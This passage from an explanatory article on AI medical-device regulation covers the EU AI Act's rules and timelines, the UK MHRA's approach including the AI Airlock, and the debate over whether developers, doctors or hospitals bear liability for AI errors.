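The Act also addresses systems that learn in use. Under Article 15, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem that arises when clinicians pick up a tool's biases and then rate the tool. Article 43 has a counterpart to the American change control plan. A change does not require a new assessment if the developer defined it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

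The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies its high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties would not apply directly. Because these proposals could change the date, developers should take it from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

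### United Kingdom

Great Britain's binding rules are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern AI, though Parliament has amended them since. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. The rules have no requirements on labelling or automation bias like those in the EU's AI Act. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, has so far worked on AI mainly through guidance and pilot schemes. In 2023 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for change control plans. Its AI Airlock, which began in 2024, lets companies test products under supervision while the regulator learns which rules cause difficulty. In 2025 it set up a national commission, which has no power to make rules, to advise on a new framework.

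An arrangement like the Airlock would suit the problem of shared judgements because a regulator could compare clinicians' approval of a device's outputs with confirmed diagnoses before deciding what evidence to require from all manufacturers.

### Responsibility for errors

In the US consultation, groups representing care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be accountable. The American Medical Association had earlier asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

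Others put the duty on the doctor. At a 2025 discussion covered in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one panellist said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and therefore need to know exactly what the tools can do. The US exemption also leaves the judgement to the doctor, since it applies only if the professional is not meant to rely mainly on the software. A company can therefore avoid FDA review on the ground that doctors will check the software's advice, and argue after an error that the doctor should have done so.

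The providers' argument is strongest for mistakes that come from training. The developer chose the raters, the instructions, the criteria and the weights, and it can test thousands of cases. A doctor who sees one answer can't tell that raters consistently approved the same mistake. But the doctor may know something the software doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug or lives alone. It would be fair to hold developers responsible for errors that proper testing would have found, and doctors responsible for ignoring facts that only they had. Hospitals should be held responsible if they disable warnings or leave no time for checking.

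There is little reason to blame the clinicians who rated the training answers. They judged answers for a developer, often in under a minute and without the patient's chart, and had no say in how the developer used their ratings.

FDA clearance doesn't settle who pays when the software's advice harms a patient, because US courts decide most such claims under state law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to show that the advice was defective, and the developer's records of how raters voted and which warnings the developer overruled could become evidence.
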